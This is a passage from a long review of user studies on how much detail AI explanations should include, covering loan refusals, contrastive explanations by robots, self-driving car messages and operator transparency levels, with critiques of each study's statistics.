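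In the comparison with the clear difference, Filter Knowledge instead removed observations and forecasts about a particular place and time, which hardly fit the researchers' own definition of background knowledge. It cut a forecast of high humidity from a prediction of thunderstorm asthma, and reports of swelling ground and gray steam from a prediction that a volcano would erupt. In one cyclone scenario, it removed the forecast wind speed. The shortened explanation still included the fact that a wind speed of 130 km/h makes a cyclone category 2, but not that this cyclone was expected to have that wind speed.

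Blom and colleagues conclude that the kind of information in an explanation matters more than whether the explanation is simple or complex. Their results support this, but the kinds that mattered differed slightly from the ones they had defined. Readers missed omitted facts that they could not have supplied themselves, but not those they already knew.

The average ratings don't support the paper's claim that participants gave lower ratings to explanations containing common-sense information. In the comparison that included the heatwave, the version with the obvious facts scored slightly higher on four of the five questions and 0.06 points lower on the fifth, satisfaction. Participants called such facts unnecessary but barely marked explanations down for including them, much as Bechlivanidis's participants often tolerated the mention of the sand's color.

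Some systems shorten explanations based on what a particular reader already knows. *Personalised Explanations in Long-term Human-Robot Interactions* (2025) describes a robot that is meant to shorten its explanations only on topics the user knows about. It shortens them less after a month than after a week, because the user may have forgotten. *Evonne* (2022), a program for viewing logical proofs, lets readers mark the terms they know and hide parts of a proof themselves.

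### How reliable the ratings are

Blom and colleagues ran 45 significance tests, one for each question in each comparison. They used a threshold of 0.1, twice the usual 0.05, and reported no correction for the number of tests. Even if readers had no preference, about four or five tests would be expected to pass by chance.

The main pattern holds under a much stricter significance threshold of about 0.001 (0.05 divided by 45). Of the 45 results, 22 still meet it, including all five in the last row of the table above and four of the five for the humidity and volcano scenarios. None of the results for restatements do.

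The researchers did not apply their own threshold consistently. The paper reports that the longest version did no better than the version without restatements on any question, but its detailed results show higher ratings for sufficient detail (5.89 against 5.51) and completeness (5.89 against 5.35). Both differences have a p-value of 0.018, which would pass even the usual threshold. The longest version scored lower on satisfaction (5.14 against 5.57) and trustworthiness (5.46 against 5.70), though not reliably. Repeating every fact may therefore have made the explanation look more thorough without making people like it more. Two of the five questions ask about detail and completeness, which gives longer versions an advantage.

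The number of ratings is also puzzling. If 111 people rated six pairs each, each of the nine comparisons should have had about 74 raters, but the paper reports between 33 and 39. Using one scenario per comparison would have produced roughly that number, but the paper does not explain the difference.

Blom and colleagues acknowledge that the five people with defence backgrounds add useful comments but little statistical evidence. The five rated only maritime scenarios, and not all of them worked in that field. They tended to rate the longer explanations slightly higher, objected to repetition, and mostly used the footnotes to confirm what they already believed.

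A bigger limitation is that participants didn't have to use the explanations. They were told to imagine being an analyst who had to make a critical decision, but they never decided whether to send a patrol boat, and no question tested whether they could spot a false alarm. The ratings therefore show which cuts people noticed and disliked, but not which cuts would have led an analyst to a worse decision.

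### Cutting details in a task

In *The Dual Role of Abstracting over the Irrelevant in Symbolic Explanations* (Saribatur, Langer and Schmid, 2026), just under 100 participants learned to classify invented flowers, mushrooms and cacti by features such as whether a cactus grows slowly. For each kind, they studied two examples with explanations and then classified six new ones without explanations.

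One group read full explanations. A second read explanations that merged details leading to the same result, so that a flower's habitat became "water or mud". A third read explanations that left out details that made no difference among the plants in the study, such as spiky leaves if every flower had them. A fourth read explanations with both changes.

People who read explanations with merged details classified the new plants more accurately than people who read full explanations, whether or not the researchers had also removed details. Removing details alone did not reliably improve accuracy. People whose explanations had details both merged and removed also answered faster than those who read full explanations or explanations with only merged details. All four groups rated their explanations about equally useful, so a preference measure would have missed these benefits. The evidence is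 limited, because the groups had between 15 and 44 people and the overall effect on accuracy was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049).

Saribatur and colleagues use a more precise test for what to remove than "background knowledge". A detail can be removed if leaving it out would not change the answer in any of the cases being considered. If those cases are ships in various bays, an explanation can omit that Gull Bay is a body of water, since every bay is, but it has to mention that Gull Bay is a marine reserve, since most bays are not.

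This test works less well for Dana's letter. The starting score and the cut-off are the same for every applicant, so the test would remove both. Filter Knowledge would probably remove them too, since the program held both figures before Dana applied. A bank employee who already knows the figures doesn't need them in the letter, but Dana needs them to notice that the letter leaves something out.

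## Loans, diagnoses and film suggestions: six explanation styles ranked

Readers may judge an explanation differently when the decision is about them. In a survey experiment published in 2025, Ahn and colleagues asked 698 people in the United States to imagine that an AI system had decided something about their own lives. Each person read one of six stories:

- A bank refused them a loan.
- A diagnosis tool found that they were at risk of acute coronary syndrome, a serious heart condition.
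- A diagnosis tool found that their chest pain and dizziness were harmless.
- A streaming service suggested films they liked.
- A streaming service suggested films they didn't like.
- A driving app predicted that they would reach an important meeting 20 minutes late.

Participants then ranked six explanations of the decision on whether they were detailed enough, understandable, trustworthy and useful, and on overall preference.

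### Six ways to explain a refusal

The table paraphrases the six explanations from the loan story.

| Style | What the applicant reads |
|---|---|
| Complete | You have always repaid on time, and you have a good credit score of 750, credit of $10,000 and $20,000 in a checking account. But you are unemployed with no income, and you are a single woman who pays rent. |
| Counterfactual | You could have got the loan if you had a job paying more than $40,000 a year. |
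| Contrast with another person | We refused you because you have no job and no income. A customer we approved had a job and earned $32,500 more than you. |
| Contrast with your past | Two years ago you got a loan because you had a job paying more than $40,000. Now you have no job and no income. |
| Similar case in full | The most similar customer we refused also repaid on time, had a good credit score (600) and similar balances, and had no job or income. You are both single women in your mid-forties. |
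| Similar case in brief | The most similar customer we refused has a credit score 150 points lower than yours, though still good, has $1,000 more credit, and is single. |

The complete style comes closest to an exhaustive explanation, but it doesn't show how much each fact mattered, and it mixes facts that counted against the applicant with those that counted in her favor.

Every short explanation compares the applicant with someone else or with a different version of herself. None simply gives her lack of a job and income as the reason. If people rank the complete style first, we can't tell whether they want more factors or just dislike comparisons. The brief similar case also gives no reason for the refusal. The bank refused both customers, so the differences between them can't explain it.

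### The complete style came first

Across all six stories, the complete style ranked first and the brief similar case ranked last on every question. The counterfactual ranked second to last for detail and understandability.

Participants' written comments seem to contradict this. The 524 people who described what they wanted from an explanation used the word "easy" 126 times and "clear" 66 times, but "detailed" only 34 times. Another set of rankings helps explain this. The complete style ranked below four of the other styles for how easily people could pick out the important information, but first for how much it helped them understand the decision. People apparently found the long explanation harder to take in but thought it was worth the effort, much as Anik and Bunt's participants preferred detailed descriptions of training data even though they took more mental effort to read.

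The complete style did not clearly lead in every story. For the late arrival, participants valued a contrast with their usual journey about as highly. In that explanation, heavy snow had fallen overnight, while their usual trips were free of snow. For the heart risk, a contrast with a healthier person did about as well as the complete style. For the refused loan, the counterfactual and the contrast with another person were the most popular.

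### Why a refused loan might call for a short answer

Ahn and colleagues suggest that these two styles suit decisions that people either win or lose. A more specific reason may be that a refused applicant can often do something about the result. The counterfactual gives her a target, a job paying more than $40,000, while the complete explanation leaves her to work out which of its many facts led to the refusal. Some participants wrote that the counterfactual and the contrast with another person gave them something to apply to their own lives.

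Bad news alone doesn't seem to be enough to make people prefer a short explanation. The late driver also got bad news but could do nothing about the snow. The person at risk of heart disease could lower their cholesterol, yet the complete style remained competitive in that story. Participants felt less able to interpret medical information on their own, which may have made them reluctant to give up the other factors. For the loan, many already had a view about what mattered. Employment and income, the only two factors the short explanations named, each came up 17 times in their comments, and one person wrote that no other reason mattered.

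Some participants may also have marked the complete explanation down because it read like an admission of discrimination, rather than because it was long. It described the applicant as a single woman, and American lenders may not refuse people for being single or female. Five participants given the loan story objected to the use of personal characteristics such as sex, marital status or age. The full similar case also mentioned the applicant's sex and marital status, and it did worse in the loan story than elsewhere. The study included only one loan story, so we can't tell how much each reason contributed.

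The applicant in the study also had one overwhelming obstacle, which a single sentence could describe, whereas Dana had several smaller ones. She would have got the loan without her two missed payments, but she can't undo them. She could work on her repayments if the bank told her that lower ones would have got her the loan, so a bank that wants useful counterfactuals would have to choose factors that applicants can change.

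### What the rankings can't show

Readers of the loan story only imagined being refused, in a survey that took about 12 minutes. Someone who needs the money may read an explanation more carefully, or may be too upset to read a long one. Each story had only about 116 readers, so the result for the loan is less certain than the overall result.

Participants ranked all six explanations of the same decision. As in other side-by-side designs, the direct comparison may have drawn attention to what the short explanations left out and made small preferences look large.

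Ahn and colleagues acknowledge that they measured how well people felt they understood the decision, not how well they actually understood it. They also told participants to assume that the AI was reliable. The rankings therefore don't show which style would help an applicant notice that the bank had used the wrong income.

The surveys took place between January and April 2022, before ChatGPT appeared. People now used to asking chatbots for more detail may mind a short first answer less. Ahn and colleagues recommend chatbots that let people choose between simple and detailed explanations, but they did not test one.

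### Adding a contrast instead of replacing the reasons

Contrastive explanations did better in two experiments with decision trees. In the first, Maruf, Zukerman and colleagues told 83 people to imagine that they ran a childcare center or worked in sales for a phone company (*Influence of Context on Users’ Views about Explanations for Decision-Tree Predictions*, 2023). An AI predicted whether the center would accept a child, or whether a customer would leave.

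For each case, participants saw two explanations side by side. The basic one listed the facts that led to the prediction. The contrastive one also covered a result that people might have expected instead. For example, participants read that one might expect a child who already has good childcare to go on the waiting list, but that such children almost always get priority if they are in average health and their parents have demanding jobs.

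| Setting | Preferred contrastive | Preferred basic | Liked both | Liked neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Childcare center (205 judgments) | 112 | 45 | 13 | 35 |
| Phone company (252 judgments) | 117 | 78 | 11 | 46 |

In the phone company setting, people reliably preferred the contrastive version only when the prediction differed from their own guess. This fits Van Bouwel and Weber's view that people ask contrastive questions when something surprises them. In the childcare setting, people preferred the contrastive version whether or not the prediction matched their guess.

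The contrastive explanations averaged 60 words and the basic ones 29, so people may have just liked getting more information. Maruf and colleagues argue that length can't be the only reason, because some of the longer explanations did no better than the basic ones. One such kind explained why a particular fact had made no difference, even when people would already expect the prediction. For the phone company, 14 judgments favored this kind and 20 favored the shorter version. People apparently had little use for a contrast when the prediction was unsurprising.

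These results don't really conflict with the rankings from Ahn and colleagues. In their study, the contrast replaced most of the applicant's details, whereas this experiment added it to the reasons people were already getting, so the contrastive version was also the more complete one.

### What people want to do with the answer

In Maruf and colleagues' second experiment, 89 participants each pretended to be three patients whose risk of heart disease an AI had predicted. Their aim was to understand the prediction for one patient, change it for another and keep it the same for the third. They first read a basic explanation, then picked at least three follow-up questions from a list of six and rated the answers.

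Many people wanted to know what would lead to a different prediction. This question ranked first when the goal was to understand or change the prediction, and second when the goal was to keep it the same. For a man at high risk, a typical answer was that the AI would put him at low risk if his total cholesterol were no longer high or his HDL ("good") cholesterol rose to the best level.

When people wanted to change the prediction, they did not always find the most complete answer the most useful. The table shows average ratings out of seven.

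| Answer | Complete | Useful for changing the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Basic explanation | 4.60 | 5.12 |
| List of the factors the AI uses | 6.06 | 5.27 |
| What would lead to a different prediction | 5.71 | 6.27 |

Only the answer in the last row was reliably more useful than the basic explanation. When the aim was to understand the prediction, no answer was reliably more useful than any other. A list of all the factors can therefore seem thorough without telling people what to do. This supports the idea that Ahn's loan applicants wanted something to act on. But each aim came with a different patient, so the patients' circumstances could explain some of the differences.

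Participants wanted more than the basic explanation, but not every detail. They said they needed less additional information after the third answer than after the first or second, and they asked a fourth question only 5 percent of the time. But they had to ask three questions before they could move on, so these results don't show that three is the right number.

None of these ratings test whether an explanation worked. In 2023, Lenart Celar and Ruth Byrne tested this by comparing counterfactual explanations with causal ones in four experiments with 731 people. Both kinds can name the same factor, so neither has to be more complete than the other.

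In the experiments, the AI made decisions about drinking and driving, a familiar topic for participants, and about chemical safety, an unfamiliar one. In the first experiment, people judged the counterfactuals more helpful but were no better at predicting the AI's decisions, which matches the result from Warren and colleagues described earlier. In the second experiment, people made the decisions themselves, and counterfactuals improved their accuracy more than causal explanations did. People's preference for counterfactuals was therefore a good guide to how accurately they made their own decisions, but a poor guide to how well they predicted the AI's.

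Familiarity helped only when the AI was right. When the AI made mistakes, people judged less accurately in the familiar subject than in the unfamiliar one. A faulty refusal could similarly confuse a loan applicant who thinks she knows how lending works, though the experiments didn't cover lending.

### One, two or three factors

A study at Bielefeld University varied the number of factors directly. In early 2024, Liedeker, Düsing and colleagues, in *An Empirical Investigation of Users’ Assessment of XAI Explanations*, asked 280 people to rate explanations of credit decisions that named one, two or three factors. Each participant saw one of three types:

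- plain explanations, which named the factors behind the decision
- counterfactuals
- complex counterfactuals, which added that the decision would have stayed the same even if something else had been different.

Participants rated explanations with one factor as understandable less than 75 percent of the time, compared with over 80 percent for those with two or three. Two factors did slightly better than three, and Liedeker and colleagues describe this as a "sweet spot". But the share of ratings in which participants found the detail sufficient rose from about 35 percent with one factor to 50 percent with two and 60 percent with three.

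The best number of factors also depended on the type of explanation. Plain explanations became more understandable with every added factor. Counterfactuals stayed about the same, and only the complex counterfactuals became less understandable. Added factors may have made explanations harder to understand only when the sentence was already hard to follow. Nobody saw more than three factors, so we can't tell from this study whether Dana would do better with five factors than with two.

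These results are preliminary, and some of the percentages don't fit together. When the researchers grouped the ratings by number of factors, over 80 percent were positive in two of the three groups, but when they grouped them by type of explanation, no type got more than about 75 percent. Both groupings should cover the same ratings, and the paper does not explain the difference. The study gives some support for naming more than one factor, but not for limiting explanations to two.

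### Who wants less detail

Average preferences may hide differences between people. Ahn and colleagues asked participants about their age, their education and how they usually make decisions. People with more education found the complete style more understandable, but age and decision-making style had mostly indirect effects, and these were tiny.

The researchers measured each link in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's scores vary. Younger participants were somewhat more likely to avoid making decisions (0.14). People who avoid decisions felt less able to make sense of the information (−0.11), and people who felt less able found the brief similar case more useful (−0.10). Multiplying the three links gives the effect of age along this route:

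0.14 × −0.11 × −0.10 ≈ 0.0015

Being younger raised the rated usefulness of that explanation by less than two thousandths of a standard deviation. More rational decision-makers felt more motivated to look into a decision, but this link was also weak (0.07). Ahn and colleagues recommend tailoring explanations to people's traits, but effects this small are of little use to designers. The differences between the six stories seem to have mattered more than these traits.

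People also disagreed about comparisons. Of the 77 who commented on them, 13 wanted no comparisons at all, 14 didn't want to be compared with others, and 17 liked being compared with typical or similar people. A bank that described Omar's case in Dana's letter would please some applicants and annoy others.

Personality may also affect how people respond to explanations. Pias, Akter and colleagues (2024), in *The Drawback of Insight*, showed about 225 people blurred pictures that an AI had labeled. Some participants saw only the label, such as "trophy". Others also read an empty reason (it looks like a trophy) or a real one (it has a gold-colored cup and a white base). People who were less comfortable with technology, or who scored higher on neuroticism (a tendency towards anxiety and other unpleasant emotions), agreed with the AI more when it gave no reason.

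The evidence falls well short of supporting Pias and colleagues' conclusion that systems should not give such people explanations. Participants rated how far they agreed with each label, not how much explanation they wanted, and more agreement doesn't help when the AI is wrong, as it was for one picture in five. Empty reasons lowered agreement among these participants much as real ones did, so the drop can't be due to the amount of useful detail.

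Research on consumer products gives stronger evidence that some people want less detail. In 2013 Philip Fernbach, Steven Sloman and colleagues gave people explanations of unfamiliar products, with varying amounts of detail about how the products worked. They also gave them the cognitive reflection test, three short problems whose obvious answers are wrong. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents, because with a 10-cent ball the bat would cost $1.10 and the total would be $1.20.

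People who did well on the test were dissatisfied with superficial explanations and wanted to know the mechanism. Fernbach and colleagues called them "explanation fiends". People who did badly, the "explanation foes", felt they understood less after a detailed explanation than after a rough one, and they liked the product less. After having to explain a product themselves, the fiends were willing to pay more for it and the foes less.

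Fernbach and colleagues suggest that detail removes the foes' illusion of understanding. People who did badly on the test were more prone to the illusion of explanatory depth. If detail does remove that illusion, then foes who feel they understand less after reading it are partly correcting an overestimate. A short explanation would leave them more satisfied, but it might also leave them believing that they understand something they don't. Alternatively, the detailed explanations may have been too hard for them, since the test also requires some skill with numbers, and in that case the detail wouldn't have helped them.

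Researchers would need to test what each group learned, as well as how they felt, to tell these possibilities apart. If Dana were an explanation foe and said the two-factor letter was clearer than the full list, the bank could check whether she understood it by asking if paying off her debts would have been enough to get her the loan.

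## Robots asked "why this and not that?"

Someone who wants a shorter explanation can ask a narrower question. Blom and colleagues cut certain types of statement from a proof, regardless of what the reader wanted to know. In Winikoff's *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026), what is left out depends on the question. If a person asks a robot why it did one thing instead of another, the answer omits reasons that apply equally to both.

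A BDI (belief, desire, intention) agent is a program that chooses its actions using facts it has recorded (its beliefs) and goals it has been given (its desires). The method also uses recorded preferences between options, because people cite beliefs, goals and preferences when they explain their own actions.

### Six reasons for fetching a staff card

Winikoff's example is an agent whose goal is to get coffee. It has three options:

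- The kitchen has free but poor coffee. The agent needs a staff card, either its own or a colleague's.
- Ann's office has decent free coffee, but Ann has to be there.
- The shop has good but expensive coffee, so the agent needs money.

This time Ann is out, the agent has money, and both cards are available. The agent fetches its own card, goes to the kitchen and gets the coffee. The full answer to "Why did you get your own staff card?" has six factors, but only two remain if the person adds "instead of a colleague's".

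| Factor in the full answer | With the foil | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's goal was to get kitchen coffee. | Removed | A colleague's card would have served the same goal. |
| A staff card was available. | Removed | The kitchen option required this whichever card the agent used. |
| Ann was not in her office. | Removed | This affected where to get coffee, not which card to use. |
| The agent preferred kitchen coffee to shop coffee. | Removed | This also affected only where to get coffee. |
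| The agent had its own card. | Kept | It could not have used its own card otherwise. |
| The agent preferred its own card to a colleague's. | Kept | This settled the choice between the two cards. |

The agent chose where to get coffee and then which card to use. Winikoff represents such choices as a tree, with the main goal at the top and the possible actions at the ends of the branches. The method finds where the path to the actual action splits from the path to the foil. It removes goals and conditions that both paths share, along with reasons for choices made above the split.

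It also removes whatever made earlier actions possible. Winikoff bases this on the philosopher Paul Grice's maxims of conversation. Someone who asks about one step presumably found the earlier steps unsurprising, so the answer need not explain them.

A different foil may not shorten the explanation at all. If the person asks why the agent got its own card instead of going to the shop, the two paths split at the choice of where to get coffee, and Winikoff's rules keep all six factors. These include Ann's absence, which doesn't help to explain why the agent chose the kitchen over the shop.

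People often ask "why?" without naming a foil. The method then considers every action the agent could have started with instead, and keeps any factor that would appear in the answer for at least one of them. In the coffee example, going to the shop is one of those actions, so a plain "why?" gets the full list of factors. Lipton similarly thought that a question with no specific foil calls for all the causes.

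### Longer plans, but not longer answers

To test how much the method shortens explanations, Winikoff generated 1,000 random trees, each with at least 20 goals and actions. For every action in a tree, a program compared the full answer with the contrastive answer for each possible foil. Once the full answer had more than ten factors, the typical contrastive answer stayed about the same length, however many more were added. Contrastive answers were also much shorter than full ones for two trees from a programming competition, one for controlling an elevator and one for logistics.

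The result makes sense because a full answer includes reasons from every choice that led to the action. A more complicated plan has more of these choices, but many come before the split and have nothing to do with the foil.

However, every question in this test named its foil, so the test doesn't show how much shorter the answers would be if people just asked "why?". Because it used random trees, it also can't show whether the remaining factors are the ones a person wanted to know about.

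### Pancakes and a rescue drone

Winikoff then tested the explanations on people recruited online, and analyzed answers from 104 of them after excluding those who failed attention checks or rated trust inconsistently. Participants read three scenarios about a robot making pancakes and three about a drone helping with search and rescue. About a third read full explanations, a third read contrastive ones and a third read none. At the end, everyone saw the full and contrastive explanations of all six actions side by side and said which they preferred.

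| Action | Factors in full answer | Factors in contrastive answer | Preferred answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took ingredients from the cupboard | 5 | 1 | Contrastive |
| Mixed the ingredients by hand | 3 | 1 | Contrastive |
| Flipped the pancake with a spatula | 4 | 1 | Full |
| Moved towards a charging station | 4 | 1 | Full |
| Gave supplies to a rescuer | 7 | 3 | Neither |
| Moved towards the supply depot | 7 | 2 | Neither |

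Length alone can't explain these preferences, since the full answers were longest in the two scenarios where people had no overall preference. In one of these, the trip to the depot, one group of people favored the full answer and another favored the contrastive one.

The full answers about ingredients and mixing included obvious statements, such as that the robot wanted to make pancakes. The contrastive answer about mixing gave only the reason a person would probably have given, which was that the robot had no mixer.

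The full answers in the last two scenarios both said that the drone had a task to guide the rescuer, although the rescuer had asked for supplies. Some people may have marked these answers down for this mistake.

When each person saw only one kind of explanation, quality ratings did not differ between the two kinds, and people who saw contrastive answers were no more likely to say the amount of detail was right. The preferences appeared only when people could compare the two versions. Each group had only about 35 people, though, so the study could have missed a modest difference in the separate ratings.

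### The wrong foil

The contrastive explanation for flipping the pancake was that the robot had a spatula. This explains why the robot didn't flip the pancake by throwing it in the air, which was the foil. But participants may have been comparing the flip with leaving the pancake where it was. The full answer covered that comparison because it said that the first side was ready. The contrastive answer left this out, since the side would have to be ready for either kind of flip. Winikoff suggests that people preferred the full answer because they had a different foil in mind.

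The explanation of the drone's trip to the charging station seems to have the same problem. The drone had accepted a request to guide a rescuer, so the natural question is why it went to the station instead of helping. It went because its battery was low, but the contrastive answer left that out. It covered only why the drone moved towards the station instead of charging straight away, which it did because it wasn't there yet.

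In both scenarios, the description had already included the missing fact. People therefore knew the battery was low, but still preferred an explanation that included it. Readers may accept an explanation that omits a fact they already know, but not when that fact answers their question.

Winikoff recommends letting users name the foil. This would probably have helped in the pancake and battery cases, but it requires users to know what else the robot could have done. Someone who doesn't know that the drone could have kept guiding the rescuer can't ask why it didn't.

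### Trust that the robot has to deserve

People who read contrastive answers trusted both systems more than did people who read full ones. On a five-point scale, the median trust ratings for the pancake robot were 3.5 with contrastive answers and 3.0 with full answers. For the drone, they were 3.67 and 3.17. (Another passage in the paper swaps the two figures for full answers.) The difference for the drone was only just statistically significant.

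The group that got no explanations fell in between, at 3.33 for the pancake robot and 3.5 for the drone, and did not differ reliably from either of the other groups. So we can't tell whether contrastive answers raised trust or full answers lowered it.

There is some evidence that full explanations did harm. For flipping the pancake and moving towards the charging station, participants given full explanations were less sure that the system had done what it should than those given none. In these same two scenarios, people preferred the full explanation when they saw both, so a designer who relied on their preferences would have chosen the version that left people with more doubts.

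Winikoff speculates that explanations reduce confidence when they are too long or complex. This seems unlikely to be the whole reason here, because these two explanations had only four factors each, fewer than several others in the study. One factor listed for the charging trip was that the drone had received no new requests, which may have reminded people that it was leaving an earlier one unfinished.

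Contrastive answers also did better than full ones on two other measures, but less consistently. People felt they understood the system better in only one of the six scenarios, mixing by hand, and were more confident that the system had acted correctly in only two, mixing and taking the ingredients. With so many comparisons across scenarios and measures, one or two of these results could easily be due to chance. People who trusted technology in general tended to trust both systems more (correlations of .52 for the robot and .38 for the drone), so some of the variation in trust was unrelated to the explanations.

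Higher trust was appropriate here because both systems behaved sensibly in all six scenarios. If the drone had flown to the charging station with a full battery, an explanation that raised trust would have made people more likely to accept a mistake. Winikoff's study included no faulty actions, so it shows how the explanations affected trust but not whether they helped people know when to trust a system.

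A contrastive answer could hide a mistake. Suppose the coffee agent has wrongly recorded that Ann is out. A colleague who has just seen Ann at her desk could spot the error in the full list of six factors. The answer about the two cards is sound, but it leaves out this false belief.

Winikoff cites a 2021 study of self-driving cars by Daniel Omeiza and colleagues, which found some evidence that contrastive explanations help people work out who was accountable for a collision or near miss. These explanations did not reliably improve understanding compared with ordinary "why" explanations.

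### What a self-driving car is trying to do

All six of Winikoff's contrastive answers left out the system's goals, because the alternative would have served them too. But people may still want to hear about goals. In the experiment in *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior* (Gyevnar, Droop and colleagues, 2025), people valued explanations that mentioned what a car was trying to achieve.

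The researchers made 14 short animations of traffic seen from above, such as a car that turns right and then stops for pedestrians. Fifty-four people watched seven animations each and wrote explanations of what one car did. They answered separate questions that asked for:

- the purpose of the car's actions, by asking why it took them over different actions to reach its goal
- the influences on the car, such as other traffic
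- a counterfactual, meaning a change to the scene that would make the car act differently.

Another 382 people rated these 986 explanations for detail, completeness and how satisfying they were. The researchers averaged the three ratings into one quality score. Explanations answering the questions about purpose and influences scored slightly higher than the counterfactuals. Longer explanations and those that seemed to name more causes also scored higher, in line with the ratings of explanations from Reddit.

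When Gyevnar and colleagues considered several features of the explanations together, quality depended most on how much an explanation seemed to refer to the car's goals, desires or intentions. The same feature best predicted whether people felt the explanation helped them judge when to trust the car. It made no difference whether the people who wrote the explanations had been told that the car was driving itself.

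Taken on its own, however, purpose was not much more closely related to satisfaction than the other features were. Its correlation with satisfaction was .31, compared with .32 for references to the road layout or traffic laws and .23 for the number of causes. The same people also judged both an explanation's features and its quality, so those who liked an explanation may have rated it highly on everything.

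Giving a vague purpose didn't help much either. For the car that stopped for pedestrians, the explanation that it stopped to obey the law and keep them safe scored 4.8 out of 5, while the explanation that it "just followed the directions" scored 2.06. An explanation that mentioned the pedestrians and the sharp turn but said little about the car's goals scored 4.78.

These results give no reason to avoid contrastive questions. Gyevnar and colleagues use "contrastive" as another word for counterfactual, but in their counterfactual question they asked people to change the scene, not to explain why the car did one thing instead of another. Their question about purpose was closer to Winikoff's kind of contrast, since they asked why the car chose its actions "over different actions".

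It does suggest that an explanation should state a goal that the reader doesn't know. The raters had not been told where the car was going. Winikoff's participants already knew that the pancake robot was making pancakes, and for the first two actions they preferred answers that didn't mention that goal.

Gyevnar and colleagues think the point could apply to credit decisions, where a refused applicant may expect an explanation in terms of the bank's financial goals. Dana probably knows the bank wants its money back, but she may not know the purpose of a particular deduction.

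Gyevnar and colleagues also warn that describing a machine's purpose could let a company present a crash as if the car had made a human decision, drawing attention away from the people who designed the car. The researchers measured only what people thought of the explanations, not whether they could predict the car's next move. Participants could also read at their leisure, unlike a driver in a moving car.

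### When the result is a surprise

A method that answers contrastive questions is most useful if people ask them. Riveiro and Thill (2022), in *The challenges of providing explanations of AI systems*, studied what people want to know when an AI system does something unexpected. They showed participants examples of a system sorting texts into categories and asked what explanation they would like for each. Some participants chose from a list, and others answered in their own words.

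When the program's result matched their expectations, most people wanted no explanation. Those who did mostly asked which features of the text had led to the result. When the result was unexpected, people wanted different kinds of explanation. In their written answers, they slightly favored an explanation of how the program worked internally, but their choices from the list showed no clear favorite.

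The list of choices may have caused some of this difference. *Explanations, expectations and empirical studies* (Riveiro, 2024), a set of slides from a talk about the research, gives the choices as factual, counterfactual, a mixture of the two, other information, or no explanation. If these were the only options, anyone who wanted to know about the program's inner workings had to choose "other information". Riveiro and Thill conclude that small differences in how researchers ask the question may explain why studies of explanations disagree.

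Riveiro also describes an earlier experiment by the same pair, published in 2021. It did not support their prediction that, when the program was wrong, people would do best with a counterfactual explanation that mentioned the result those people had expected.

That is a problem for the idea that surprise leads people to ask "why this rather than that?" Maruf and colleagues found some support for the idea in their phone company setting, but their explanations kept the ordinary reasons and added a contrast.

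People may also react differently to a surprise if they suspect a mistake. Someone who sees a program label a complaint as praise may want to know how the program works, so that they can see what went wrong, rather than what separates the two categories. Riveiro suggests in the talk that people might need to learn the basics of how a system works before counterfactuals could become useful, though neither study tested that order.

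People rarely want explanations of expected results, which may also be why Winikoff's explanations did not reliably increase trust compared with giving none. Few people need to be told why a robot making pancakes takes the ingredients out of the cupboard. Contrastive answers might show a clearer benefit if the robot did something that looked wrong, such as throwing away a bowl of batter, and participants had to decide whether it had a good reason.

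## Drivers and vehicle operators: explanations during a task

The people who rated written explanations of self-driving cars could give the explanations their full attention. But a driver has to keep steering while listening to an explanation, and someone directing several drones has to watch a map while reading one. Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, have tested explanations in simulators, measuring both how well people do the task and how they feel about it.

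### A car that brakes by itself

Koo, Kwac and colleagues (2014), in *Why did my car just do that?*, had 64 students drive a 12-kilometer course in a simulator made from part of a Ford Mustang. The car braked by itself when something unexpected appeared, such as debris or a jaywalker. A quarter of the students got no explanation. The others heard one of three messages just before the car braked:

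- what the car was doing ("Car is braking")
- the reason ("Obstacle ahead")
- both ("Car is braking due to obstacle ahead").

The simulator recorded collisions, speeding, traffic light violations, missed stop signs, driving time, and how often people went over the edge of the road. Only the last differed reliably between groups. Students who heard only what the car was doing went over the edge 2.81 times on average, compared with 1.06 times for those who also heard the reason. Among students who weren't told the car was braking, hearing the reason made no difference.

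After the drive, the students rated how anxious, annoyed and frustrated they had felt. Those who heard the combined message drove most safely but reported the most negative feelings, while those who heard the reason alone reported the most positive ones. Students who heard a reason, with or without the words about braking, also rated the car more highly on qualities such as intelligence and reliability. Koo and colleagues recommend the combined message for critical situations and the reason alone when safety is not at stake.

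The evidence for that advice is weak. Koo and colleagues did not directly test whether the combined message led to safer driving than the reason alone. The result for road edges has a p-value of about 0.011, which would not meet the 0.008 threshold after correcting for six measures. The ratings of feelings are also hard to check, because higher scores are supposed to mean better feelings, but the group described as feeling worse has the higher average. Because the researchers merged three feelings into one score, we also can't tell whether the combined message made people anxious or just annoyed them.

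Koo and colleagues think the combined message overloaded drivers, although it has only seven words and names a single obstacle. They also suggest that people disliked "Car is braking" because they could already feel the car braking. That could also explain why people disliked the combined message. Students who heard only "Car is braking" drove poorly, and Koo and colleagues suggest this was because they felt the car had taken charge and paid less attention to steering, which the car did not do for them.

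The timing of an explanation may matter as well as its content. University of Michigan researchers found that explanations from a self-driving car increased trust only if people got them before the car acted, according to DBusiness' *Trust in autonomous cars increases when vehicles explain actions before executing*.

### Three levels of transparency

In research on drones and robots, "transparency" usually means how much an operator can see of what a program is doing and why. Many experiments in this field use a model that Jessie Chen and colleagues published in 2014. It builds on Mica Endsley's theory of situation awareness, in which people notice what is around them, understand what it means, and predict what will happen next. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues, 2018) describes a matching level of information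 for each of these three steps. The examples in the table come from two experiments discussed below.

| Level | What the operator sees | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The program's current state, goals and plan | "Change to convoy path recommended" |
| 2 | Its reasoning and the constraints it considered | "Activity in area: Dense Fog" |
| 3 | What it predicts will happen, and how uncertain this is | "It is uncertain how fog will affect speed" |

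A display can include level 3 without level 2. Chen and colleagues suggested that operators who are short of time might need only the plan and its predicted result. This would leave out the reasons, which are the part most like an explanation in the sense used so far.

### Accepting or rejecting a plan

Mercado and colleagues (2016), in *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*, asked people to direct several kinds of unmanned vehicle on missions. For each mission, a program recommended Plan A and offered Plan B as the second choice. In three of the eight missions, outside information, such as an intelligence report or what the commander wanted, made Plan A the wrong choice.

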